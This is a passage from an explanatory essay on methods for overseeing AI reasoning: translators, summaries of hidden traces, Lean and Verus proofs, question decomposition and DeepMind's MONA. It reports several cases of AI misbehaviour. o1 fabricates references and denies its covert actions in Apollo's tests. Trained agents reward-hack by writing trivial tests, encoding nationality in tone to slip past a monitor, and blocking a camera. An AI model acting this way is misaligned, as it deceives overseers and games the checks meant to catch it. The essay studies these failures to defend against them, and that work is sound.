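Even a perfect translator would let its reader check only the solver's answer, not the reasoning that produced it. Kim and Lee prompt the translator to use the same reasoning as the solver, but its reward depends only on the answer and the verifier's score, and the verifier never sees the solver's working. A translator that discarded this working and invented a cleaner argument for the same answer would lose no reward, and might score higher.

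Having one model solve a problem and another explain the solution is fine for some purposes. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from *explainability*, which means giving an account of how the model reasoned, whether or not the reasoning was correct. They argue that correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings. This argument is persuasive in mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or why.

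They also compare legible outputs to the written opinions that courts publish to explain and support their decisions. But suppose a judge decides a case on instinct and a clerk writes the opinion. An appeal court can check whether the ruling follows from the law and the evidence, but it can't learn from the opinion why the judge ruled that way. If the judge had taken a bribe, a well-argued opinion wouldn't reveal it.

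Something similar happened with o1, a model that OpenAI trained to write a long reasoning trace before it answers. In its system card, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI (2024) describes a user who asked o1 for papers on a technical problem. The trace suggested that the model knew it couldn't find references and shouldn't make them up, but it supplied some anyway. OpenAI's staff searched for the first one and couldn't find it.

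A reader who checked the answer could have found that the reference was probably false, but only o1's reasoning trace gave evidence that o1 had reason to know this. That evidence makes the reference look more like a fabrication than an honest mistake. A translator rewarded for convincing a verifier would have no reason to pass it on.

OpenAI looked for such cases by having another model, GPT-4o, read the traces and answers from about 100,000 artificial prompts. GPT-4o flagged 0.17% of the responses as deceptive. In about a quarter of those, the tested model had made something up and its trace contained evidence that it was aware of this. These percentages are rough because GPT-4o flagged so few responses and had been only 92% accurate on a small set of known examples.

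Using a separate translator helps this kind of oversight because the solver's trace doesn't have to please a reader, so developers can leave it untouched and have a monitor read it. But an untouched trace may still be unreadable, and even a readable one can mislead. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when a model internally settles on an answer with when that answer appears in its trace. Across nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the two often didn't match. In the most common mismatch, the model had already settled on its answer but kept writing as if it were still working it out.

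Asking the solver for an explanation afterwards is not enough either. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that models do not acknowledge the influence of the reasoning in their own traces on their outputs.

### Hidden traces and their summaries

In widely used products, the closest thing to a translator is a model that summarises another model's reasoning. When OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, it hid the raw traces and showed users a summary written by a model. Other companies have done much the same. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) lists OpenAI's models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude among the many commercial systems that no longer show raw traces.

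OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the traces, including user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring. It wanted to read the traces for signs that the model was, for example, manipulating the user. It argued that this works only if the model is free to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI couldn't train the traces to follow its content policies or suit users' preferences. But it also didn't want to show users traces without that training. Showing users a summary lets OpenAI leave the trace as it is.

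This resembles Kirchner and colleagues' argument for a translator, but OpenAI said it trained the summariser to avoid disallowed content and didn't describe training it to make answers checkable. It found that in 0.06% of responses, the summary contained such content and the answer didn't. It also checked that summaries didn't improperly repeat training data. For the later models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported that the summariser scored 0.95 on a test of whether its text broke content rules. Neither account includes a test of whether the summaries matched the traces.

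Anthropic's stated aims for its summaries are a little closer to explanation. Its developer guide, *Extended thinking*, says that summaries keep the key ideas of Claude's thinking, add little delay and prevent misuse. A different model writes them, and Anthropic says the thinking model doesn't see them. For Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic hides even the summary unless a developer asks for it.

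Kim and Lee's translations are arguments for an answer, which the reader can check regardless of where they came from. These summaries instead describe reasoning that the reader can't see, so the reader has to trust them. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that displayed summaries were about a fifth as long as the hidden traces and sometimes misstated them.

Some summaries are missing altogether. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models used about 1,700 to 3,500 tokens for hidden reasoning, but the summary was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases across the three prompt settings. The researchers considered the summaries too unreliable to judge and scored only the final assessments, which is a serious limitation for a study of how models reason about law.

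Hiding the traces also limits who can oversee the process. OpenAI can monitor o1's raw traces, but outsiders depend on what it chooses to share. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, evaluated o1 without access to the traces and had to prompt the model for short accounts of its reasoning. In some of Apollo's tests, o1 secretly acted against the wishes of its developers or users. OpenAI reports that when Apollo questioned o1 afterwards, it denied what it had done or invented a false explanation in 99% of cases. Apollo had designed the tests to bring out such behaviour, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use, but it shows how little an evaluator can rely on a model's own account.

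## Requiring proofs that a machine can check

Both OpenAI and Kim and Lee trained language models as verifiers, so a prover with enough training could find wrong solutions that the verifiers accepted. In mathematics and some programming, developers can use a far more reliable verifier called a *proof assistant*. This program checks proofs written in a formal language, where every definition and inference has an exact meaning. Lean is probably the proof assistant that AI researchers use most.

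In the terms of the prover-verifier game, Lean is very nearly sound, since it rejects wrong proofs even when they look convincing to a reader. Requiring it lowers performance because it is less complete. Lean can't check a correct proof in ordinary English until someone rewrites it in Lean, and a model that can find the argument may still fail to rewrite it.

### What Lean checks

Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, it can look like this:

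```
theorem sum_even (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line states that if natural numbers *m* and *n* are both even, then *m* + *n* is even. The other lines are the proof. Because *m* and *n* are even, *m* equals *a* + *a* and *n* equals *b* + *b* for some numbers *a* and *b*. The last line gives *a* + *b* as the number whose double is *m* + *n*, and uses an automatic procedure called *omega* for the arithmetic.

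Lean expands this into a fully detailed proof and passes it to the *kernel*, a small program that checks whether every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few axioms. Nobody has to trust omega, or the model that wrote the proof, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. (The kernel could itself contain a bug, but it is small enough for experts to examine closely.)

An author can also write *sorry* in place of a missing proof, and Lean will accept the rest of the file with a warning. Anyone relying on a Lean proof should therefore confirm that it contains no *sorry*, adds no unusual axioms and leaves the original statement unchanged. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) enforced all three conditions and then rechecked every accepted proof in a clean copy of the project.

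The kernel can't check whether the statement is the one its author meant. Suppose the author mistyped the conclusion as `Even (m + m)`. That is true for every *m*, so it is easy to prove and the kernel accepts the proof, but we learn nothing about *n*.

Mathematicians also leave out assumptions that must be stated in Lean. In *MA-ProofBench*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) translated into Lean a doctoral exam question about whether a certain kind of set always contains a point nearest to any given point. The claim is false as the examiners wrote it, because an empty set contains no points, so the team had to add the premise that the set isn't empty. To catch such problems, three other experts translated each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, and at least two had to approve it.

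### Written and formal proofs of the same theorems

Pu and colleagues' test set, from June 2026, contains 200 theorems in mathematical analysis. Half come from undergraduate textbooks and half from doctoral exams. Three open models attempted all of them both in ordinary writing and in Lean, with these numbers of successes out of 100:

| Model | Undergraduate, written | Undergraduate, Lean | Doctoral, written | Doctoral, Lean |
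|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90 | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 85 | 7 | 66 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 66 | 1 | 42 | 0 |

The models had 32 attempts at proving each theorem in Lean and only one at a written proof, which makes the gap look smaller than it was. But GPT-5.5 graded the written proofs, and it may have passed mistakes that Lean's kernel would have caught. The models also didn't get Lean's error messages, which human users see constantly. GPT-5.5 did best in Lean but proved only 16 of the undergraduate theorems and 5 of the doctoral ones, with eight attempts at each.

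Many of the failures had little to do with mathematics. Models left gaps in the proof or cited theorems that don't exist in Mathlib, Lean's main library. In another example, from *MathAdv* (2026), a model used a command for linear arithmetic where the proof needed reasoning about divisibility.

Olympiad problems show a similar gap. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites human experts' grades for Gemini 2.5 Pro's written proofs, which scored 55.2% on 30 basic problems and 17.6% on 30 advanced ones. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 20.0% and 3.3% of the same problems in Lean, even with 128 attempts at each. Neither figure rose when the team gave it a correct written proof to translate. The comparison uses two versions of Gemini, but the better model had the lower scores.

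### Planning in English, then proving in Lean

Kung and colleagues, most of them at Google, built LEAP to close this gap without training a new model. LEAP has Gemini 3.1 Pro write an ordinary proof and then translate it into Lean. If Lean rejects the translation, Gemini revises it using the error messages.

If this fails, Gemini writes a plan in English that splits the theorem into smaller claims, called lemmas, and turns the plan into a Lean sketch. The sketch must prove the theorem assuming the lemmas hold, and only the lemmas may contain `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. LEAP then tries to prove each lemma in the same way, and keeps every proved lemma for reuse. Unlike Kim and Lee's translator, Gemini must write proofs that pass a kernel's checks, so it can't skip a step.

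Lean can confirm that a sketch is valid, but not that it is useful. In one run, Gemini expanded the definitions in a claim, reversed the expansion and proposed the original claim as a new lemma. LEAP therefore has a language model review each plan and reject lemmas that don't make the problem easier. Without the reviewer, LEAP failed eight times on the one Putnam problem used to test this.

Some separate evidence suggests that splitting proofs helps. *ProofGap* (2026), which uses exercises from one analysis textbook, found single steps much easier to prove formally than whole theorems. When models failed to prove a theorem, they could still prove at least one of its steps in 72–78% of cases.

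LEAP solved 83.3% of the basic olympiad problems and 56.7% of the advanced ones, with two runs at each. It also solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition in which the median human score was 2 out of 120. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of these problems in 128 direct attempts. The Putnam proofs took LEAP 822 minutes in total and about 28 million tokens.

LEAP's scores in Lean are higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for written proofs, but LEAP used a newer model and far more computing, so the comparison doesn't show that the tax has gone. A fair test would give Gemini 3.1 Pro the same amount of computing to write and revise ordinary proofs, but Kung and colleagues didn't run one. LEAP is still clearly weak at geometry, solving only one of the six basic problems and one of the eight advanced ones.

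For one very hard problem, formalising the solution seems to have added only modestly to the time taken. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, which would be about a fifth more time. This is the company's own account of a single case, and hours don't measure how much computing each stage used.

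### Verified programs

A verified program comes with a *specification*, which states what inputs the program may receive and what must be true of its output, and a proof that the code meets it. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust, using the Verus verifier. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, wrote code that passed the tests for 97.51% of the problems when given a plain description. When it was given the code and the specification and had to write only the proof, it succeeded on 13.82%. When it had to write the specification, code and proof, it succeeded on 6.76%.

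This is the best pair of figures for programming because the model and the problems are the same. But passing tests is an easier standard than a proof, so some of the 97.51% may contain bugs the tests missed.

The figure for proofs soon went out of date. In October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues at Asymptotic, a company that develops verification tools, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems in a slightly different version of the benchmark, which covered 1,007 problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

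Opus 5.5 had the advantages of working in Lean instead of Verus and having up to three hours and 40 official checks for each theorem, which GPT-5.5 didn't have. But the newer model probably accounts for much of the improvement. Serbanuta and colleagues also tested Opus 5.5 under the benchmark's original Verus rules on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, and it failed only one. On a sample of ten theorems, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none, while its successor Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at medium effort for about 50 cents each.

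The legibility tax on this task has become small, but the models received finished code and an expert's specification, which is a lot of help.

Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, gave models the specifications but not the code for 250 contest problems in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% in a single attempt. A system that returned the verifier's errors to the model for up to 20 rounds solved 56.4%. The best model on the ordinary Python leaderboard solved 53.1%, but Breen and colleagues warn against comparing the Dafny and Python results directly, because the models, problem selection and pass criteria all differ.

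They also found a cost that the verifier couldn't register. Of the 127 easy and medium programs that their system verified, only 38 passed the contest's original tests. None of the rest gave a wrong answer, but they used too much time or memory. The specifications didn't mention speed, so the model was free to write slow code that was easier to prove correct. (Translation from Dafny into Python also slowed the programs down.)

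Part of the tax may arise only because models have had little training in the languages used for these proofs. Breen and colleagues' rough search of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, turned up more than 3,000 Python files for every Dafny file. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that the models tested together solved 26.8% of the tasks in Lean, compared with 82.2% in Dafny. It suggests that models had mostly learned Lean from mathematics and had seen much less of it used to verify code.

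### A valid proof of the wrong thing

Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result isn't negative. A program that always returns 0 passes verification, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why a high verification rate may mean very little.

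They rebuilt another team's system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on a standard set of Python problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no requirement on their output. The verifier had confirmed, for example, that they would finish running, but not that they would give the right answer. The model was largely writing programs the way the system's prompt had shown it to, so the fault lay in treating the acceptance rate as a measure of correctness.

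Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires a specification. In 6,870 attempts, ten on each of 687 LeetCode problems, it produced 1,545 fully verified programs. Of these, 229 failed hidden tests, though faults in translation or in the tests could explain some of the failures. Only 535 of the other 1,316 also passed the checks on their specifications.

Experts make these mistakes too. Xie and colleagues ran automatic checks on specifications that people had already reviewed, and found 60 that would accept wrong outputs. One was for a program that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or returns −1 twice if the number is absent. The specification also allowed −9 and −8, which aren't positions. Breen and colleagues found faults in 14 of their 250 specifications, one of which let a program pick the same object twice. In each project, about 6% of the specifications were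 faulty, even though people had been looking for errors.

Rewarding a model for verified code could make this worse if the model also writes the specification, because it could earn the reward by writing a specification that requires very little of the code.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results from an unreleased model. According to the company's statement, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people prepared manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that none of the Lean proofs contained a `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

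OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was much larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. OpenAI had selected these after giving an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. Each result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. This time, only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

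OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. A kernel would reject any proof that depended on such an error. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The company said it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

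Results without Lean proofs can be checked only by a mathematician reading the manuscript, and some manuscripts are very hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he had seen cited other people's work better.

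Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have published a systematic outside review of the collection. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release hasn't endorsed the findings.

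Even for the formalised results, someone who knows both Lean and the subject has to compare each Lean statement with the claim in the manuscript, though this is far less work than checking a long proof. A Lean proof also can't establish that a result is new or important, or that the manuscript credits the right people.

### Tasks without a formal specification

Formal proof works best as an oversight method when the statement is much shorter and clearer than the proof. Kung and colleagues' system wrote more than 5,000 lines of Lean for one research problem, and a reader who trusts Lean's kernel, the program that checks the proof, can skip nearly all of them.

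Reading a program's specification instead of its code often saves a reviewer little effort. For example, Serbanuta and colleagues' system verified a program that reverses the digits of a number, and the specification is itself a short program that reverses digits.

Nobody knows how to write a complete specification for most of what people ask AI systems to do, such as summarising a report or advising a patient. A model could draft one, but GPT-5.5 got only 57.16% of specifications right in Xie and colleagues' tests, which used contest problems that already had precise descriptions.

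Even the problem about Shawna's father can be formalised wrongly. To formalise it, someone has to write that Aliya is 3, that Shawna is 3 times as old as Aliya and that the father is 5 times as old as Shawna. Only two multiplications are then left, and a kernel can confirm the answer of 45 at once. But if the translator wrote that Shawna is 5 times as old as Aliya, the mistake OpenAI's sneaky prover made, the kernel would accept a valid proof that her father is 75.

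## Splitting work into steps an overseer can judge

Formal proof needs a specification, which most tasks don't have. But an overseer who can't judge a whole piece of work may still be able to judge small parts of it, much as an auditor who couldn't run a company can check its invoices. Developers can have a model answer a question by answering smaller questions separately. They can also reward each step during training according to how useful it looks to an overseer. In the main experiments on each approach, the model's measured score fell, though for very different reasons.

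### Answering sub-questions in isolation

A reasoning trace helps an overseer only if the answer depends on it. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (July 2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, almost all of them at Anthropic, tested whether a model would rely more on its written reasoning if it had to assemble that reasoning from separate answers.

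One of the paper's examples is the question "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?" In *factored decomposition*, the model first splits this into two sub-questions about when each band formed. It then answers each one in a fresh context, where it can't see the original question or the other sub-question, and gives 1996 for The Shins and 2004 for Paramore. Finally, it gets the original question back with the sub-questions and their answers, and chooses "yes".

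Some sub-questions depend on earlier answers. To find the age of Shawna's father, the model would have to work out that Shawna is 9 before it could ask what five times 9 is. The method therefore has the model answer whatever sub-questions it can, copy the results into the remaining ones, and repeat until it has what it needs.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared this with decomposition in a single context, where the model writes the same kind of sub-questions and answers as one continuous text and can see the original question throughout. They also tested ordinary reasoning traces and direct answers. The model, which came from the same base as Claude 1.3, answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four public tests. Two tests suit step-by-step reasoning, one covers elementary science, and one covers common misconceptions.

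| Method | Accuracy | Truncation score | Answers changed by an inserted mistake | Points lost when the user suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no examples | 72.8% | – | – | – |
| Direct answer, with examples | 79.7% | – | – | 16.6 |
| Ordinary reasoning trace | 86.0% | 10.8 | 9.6% | 21.3 |
| Decomposition in one context | 85.6% | 11.7 | 28.7% | 29.1 |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 20.5 | 33.6% | 9.2 |

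Factored decomposition scored 4.2 percentage points lower than an ordinary trace, a difference of about 50 of the 1,200 questions. Ordinary reasoning had added only 6.3 points, and factored decomposition kept a third of that gain. On the science questions it scored 85.7%, lower than answering directly after seeing some examples (88.0%).

### What a sub-question loses

Nearly all of this cost seems to come from the isolation. Decomposition in one context was only 0.4 points less accurate than an ordinary trace, a difference of about five questions, which could easily be chance. Answering the sub-questions in separate contexts cost another 3.8 points. (The two methods also differ in how the model plans its sub-questions, so this is a rough way to divide the loss.)

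The model sometimes wrote sub-questions that nobody could answer without more context. For example, "When was the other band formed?" would be clear in one continuous text, but not in a fresh context where no band has been mentioned. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the model might then ask nearly the same question again, instead of rewording it, and still get no answer. In other cases the answers supported more than one choice, and the model picked one without explaining why.

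Google's LEAP system, which proves theorems by splitting them into lemmas, largely avoids this problem because a lemma in Lean has to state every assumption it needs. Ordinary questions rely much more on what the reader already knows about the conversation.

Isolation also removes misleading information, which is why the researchers wanted it. If a user says they think the answer is "no", that remark can't bias the model when it looks up the year The Shins formed, because the remark isn't included in that step.

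### Testing whether the answer depends on the reasoning

The last three columns of the table come from tests of faithfulness.

In the truncation test, the team cut each trace short after every step and asked the model for its answer. If the model already gives its final answer after reading one line, it probably didn't need the rest. A higher score means the model needed more of the trace. Decomposition in one context scored almost the same as an ordinary trace, while factored decomposition scored about twice as high.

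In the corruption test, the model had to insert a mistake into one step, continue the reasoning from there and answer again. With an ordinary trace, the answer changed for fewer than one question in ten, so the model mostly reached the same conclusion whatever the trace contained. With factored decomposition, the answer changed for about a third of questions.

The third test checks for influences that the trace leaves out. The team added a remark in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and measured how far accuracy fell. They never saw the model mention such a remark in its reasoning, so an overseer reading the trace would miss the cause of any fall. Accuracy fell most with decomposition in one context. In another version of the test, the right choice in the examples was always "A", which made little difference to any of the methods that use reasoning.

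Subtracting the losses in the last column from the accuracies in the first changes the ranking. When the user makes a wrong suggestion, an ordinary trace would be right about 65% of the time on these questions and factored decomposition about 73%, even though factored decomposition is less accurate when the user makes no suggestion.

The corruption test can score a model as unfaithful for correcting an error. If someone changes the year for The Shins to 2006, a model that has learned the real year could disregard the mistake and still answer "yes". That recovery is useful, but the test would count it as ignoring the reasoning. Some of the accuracy of ordinary traces may come from this kind of recovery. If so, part of the trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness comes from how the researchers measured faithfulness.

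Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no access to the model's real reasoning and could only test for signs of it. They also used a single model and didn't train it to decompose questions, though such training might have reduced the loss in performance.

### Decomposition after reasoning models

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The model was an early Claude that reasoned step by step because it was prompted to, whereas current reasoning models learn to write long traces through reinforcement learning. Nobody appears to have rerun the 2023 comparison on them, so it is unknown whether factored decomposition would still lower their performance by about four points, or at all.

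Later work does cover parts of the question. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested how much individual reasoning steps matter in 16 frontier models, using sentiment and school mathematics questions. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. Models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning depended on their steps more. Writing a long trace wasn't enough to achieve this, since Grok-4 depended on its steps less in its reasoning mode than in its ordinary mode when it judged sentiment. Training may therefore have brought some of the benefit that researchers wanted from isolation in 2023, although the study doesn't compare the two. (Developers can also reward faithfulness directly, which has problems of its own.)

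Splitting a question into steps doesn't help a model that lacks the facts. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports this, but also reports that decomposition aids oversight by helping models answer "I don't know" when they lack the facts. Its main experiments used plans that people had checked by hand. A 72-billion-parameter model could write such plans fairly well, but weaker models were less dependable.

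Researchers also use decomposition simply to improve models' performance. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model writes sub-questions that guide another during its training. The second model sees the original question along with all the sub-questions. The method therefore keeps the sub-questions, which barely lowered performance in 2023, without the isolation that made the reasoning more faithful.

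### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

Factored decomposition limits what a model can see when it answers, while Google DeepMind's MONA (*myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*) limits which consequences count when developers train an AI agent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed MONA to prevent a form of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward in a way that the designers wouldn't want if they understood it.

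Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for all the reward that follows. In a task with two steps and rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, training adjusts the first action to increase *r*₁ + *r*₂. This is how an agent learns to plan, since training reinforces a first step with no immediate benefit if it leads to a large reward later. But training also reinforces a first step that sets up a trick to get reward, and an overseer may not recognise a trick spread over several harmless-looking steps.

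MONA adjusts the first action to increase *r*₁ + *a*₁ instead, where *a*₁ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful. An action that secretly sets up a trick gets no extra reward, because MONA doesn't count later rewards when it adjusts that action.

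Many developers already reward individual steps, a method called process supervision, but this isn't enough if they also pass later rewards back to earlier steps. To show this, Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same step-by-step rewards in their two language-model tasks and varied only whether the reward for the second step counted towards the first.

### Three tasks with a loophole

The agent in the first task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to exploit the missing coverage check. Asked for code to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The agent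 trained with MONA wrote code that called Python's sorting function.

The ordinary agent got the higher reward in training. But when the team ran both agents' code on good tests that neither agent had written, the MONA agent did better. The team saw the same pattern over ten runs of each method, but reports it as curves without final scores. The set-up is somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the team had to prompt it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

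The second task was to decide on loan applications. The agent first summarised an application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The team built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

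Ordinary reinforcement learning achieved an almost perfect score, while MONA's was close to 0.4. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost none in either agent's summaries. But when the team swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's performance collapsed and the MONA agent's didn't change. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 got a favourable summary when she was Welsh, but a warning that the margin "needs careful consideration" when she was English.

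The team once accidentally ran this experiment with the monitor's score reversed, so the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information in its tone, so the monitor can't have taught it to do this. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model was disinclined to mention nationality before this training began.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a grid of 16 squares. The agent should push one box into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. Apart from a small penalty for each move, the intended behaviour earns an observed reward of 1, and the trick earns 2. The designers' own scoring, which is hidden from the agent, gives 1 for the first box and −1 for the second, so the trick scores 0. The agent learned the trick under ordinary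 reinforcement learning but not under MONA.

In this task, the team could also let the agent look a few steps ahead. Looking further ahead improved its performance but eventually led it to block the camera. When the team made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to succeed at all, but they could still find a distance at which it performed well without blocking the camera. A developer who didn't know the agent might block the camera couldn't find the safe distance this way.

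Farquhar and colleagues designed these tasks to bring out multi-step reward hacking, so the results don't show how common it is elsewhere. They also built an auction task in which two agents could have learned to collude, but agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning never settled on collusion, so there was none for MONA to prevent.

### Plans that MONA gives up

MONA also rules out good plans when the overseer can't see why they are good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An expert rating moves during training would probably have rated it poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would have learned not to play it.

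In theory, MONA can avoid any loss of performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's estimates match the true long-term value of each action under the best possible plan, MONA produces an optimal agent. If the estimates instead match the value an expert would achieve by taking over after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. So an agent trained with MONA can be better than people at a task. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that such an agent might work faster than people, or find a new strategy and explain to the overseer why it would work. But letting the agent explain its strategy gives it a reason to make the explanation persuasive whether or not it is true.

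No one has measured how much performance MONA would lose in practice. The overseer would have missed a harmful strategy in each of the three tasks, but no task contained a brilliant strategy for it to miss, so the experiments had little chance to show this loss. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on their current systems because they thought people could still detect and fix most reward hacking in them.

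An overseer can recover some of the lost performance by relying more on outcomes, but this weakens the protection. In one version of the loan task, the team let a fixed copy of the model finish each application and used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to signal nationality through its tone again, because the fixed model responded to the signal. A prediction market might fail in the same way. Traders could notice the hidden signal, expect a high reward and bid up the approval without telling anyone why.

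MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, some agents wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge reliably. For a very capable system, those steps might be so small that the work becomes slow and awkward.

A commenter on the blog post worried that agents would learn actions that please the overseer but don't get anything done. A reply gives the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. If the overseer carelessly approves a click on "Menu", the next sensible action is to go back, which the overseer should approve, and then to click on "Book". The agent would waste some clicks but still book the table. The reply doesn't include a prediction of how this agent would compare with one trained on outcomes.

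### Attempts to reproduce MONA

Only one follow-up comes close to a replication, a small study by an independent researcher. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines the data DeepMind released for a neural-network version of the task. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning used the trick in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. The released data therefore match the published claim, but Heath didn't retrain those agents.

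DeepMind had calculated the overseer's approval from a policy that already performed the task perfectly in the intended way, which real overseers don't have. In his new experiments, Heath replaced that policy with simple statistical models that estimated from examples whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour or to the trick. The best of the resulting agents never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time.

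Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each version once, so the result may overstate how much performance was lost. Longer training might have restored the agent's performance, but it might also have brought back the trick. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. His overseer had also learned from examples of the trick it was meant to prevent, which a real overseer might not have.

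### Lost ability and lost exploitation

A lower score can mean that a model has become worse at its task, or that it has stopped getting credit for something its designers didn't want.

The 4.2-point drop under factored decomposition is a loss of ability. The researchers marked answers against a key and weren't training the model on the results, so it had no reward to exploit. Most of the drop in accuracy for OpenAI's checkable model is also a loss of ability, since people want correct answers from a model that does mathematics.

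In the programming task, the ordinary agent earned more reward than the MONA agent by making its tests trivial, and its code didn't work. To a developer who looked only at the training reward, MONA would have seemed to lower performance, even though the agent trained with it was better at programming.

The loan task is harder to classify. An agent that ignored nationality was right 70% of the time, while the ordinary agent was right nearly 100% of the time, because nationality did predict which loans were good in this invented data. The ordinary agent's extra accuracy counts as exploitation only because the designers had decided that lenders shouldn't use nationality. Whether the lost accuracy was worth having therefore depends on what the designers wanted as well as on whether the answers were right.

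Farquhar, Lindner and Shah suggest telling the two kinds of loss apart with a high-quality evaluation not used in training, like the separate tests in the programming task. Developers can also change a feature they suspect the agent of using, as the team did with nationality. Both checks require someone who can recognise good work or guess the trick, but MONA is meant for agents whose plans people can no longer judge. If such an agent scored lower under MONA, its developer might have no way to tell whether training had removed a trick like blocking the camera or a move like AlphaGo's.

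## Rewarding readable and faithful reasoning

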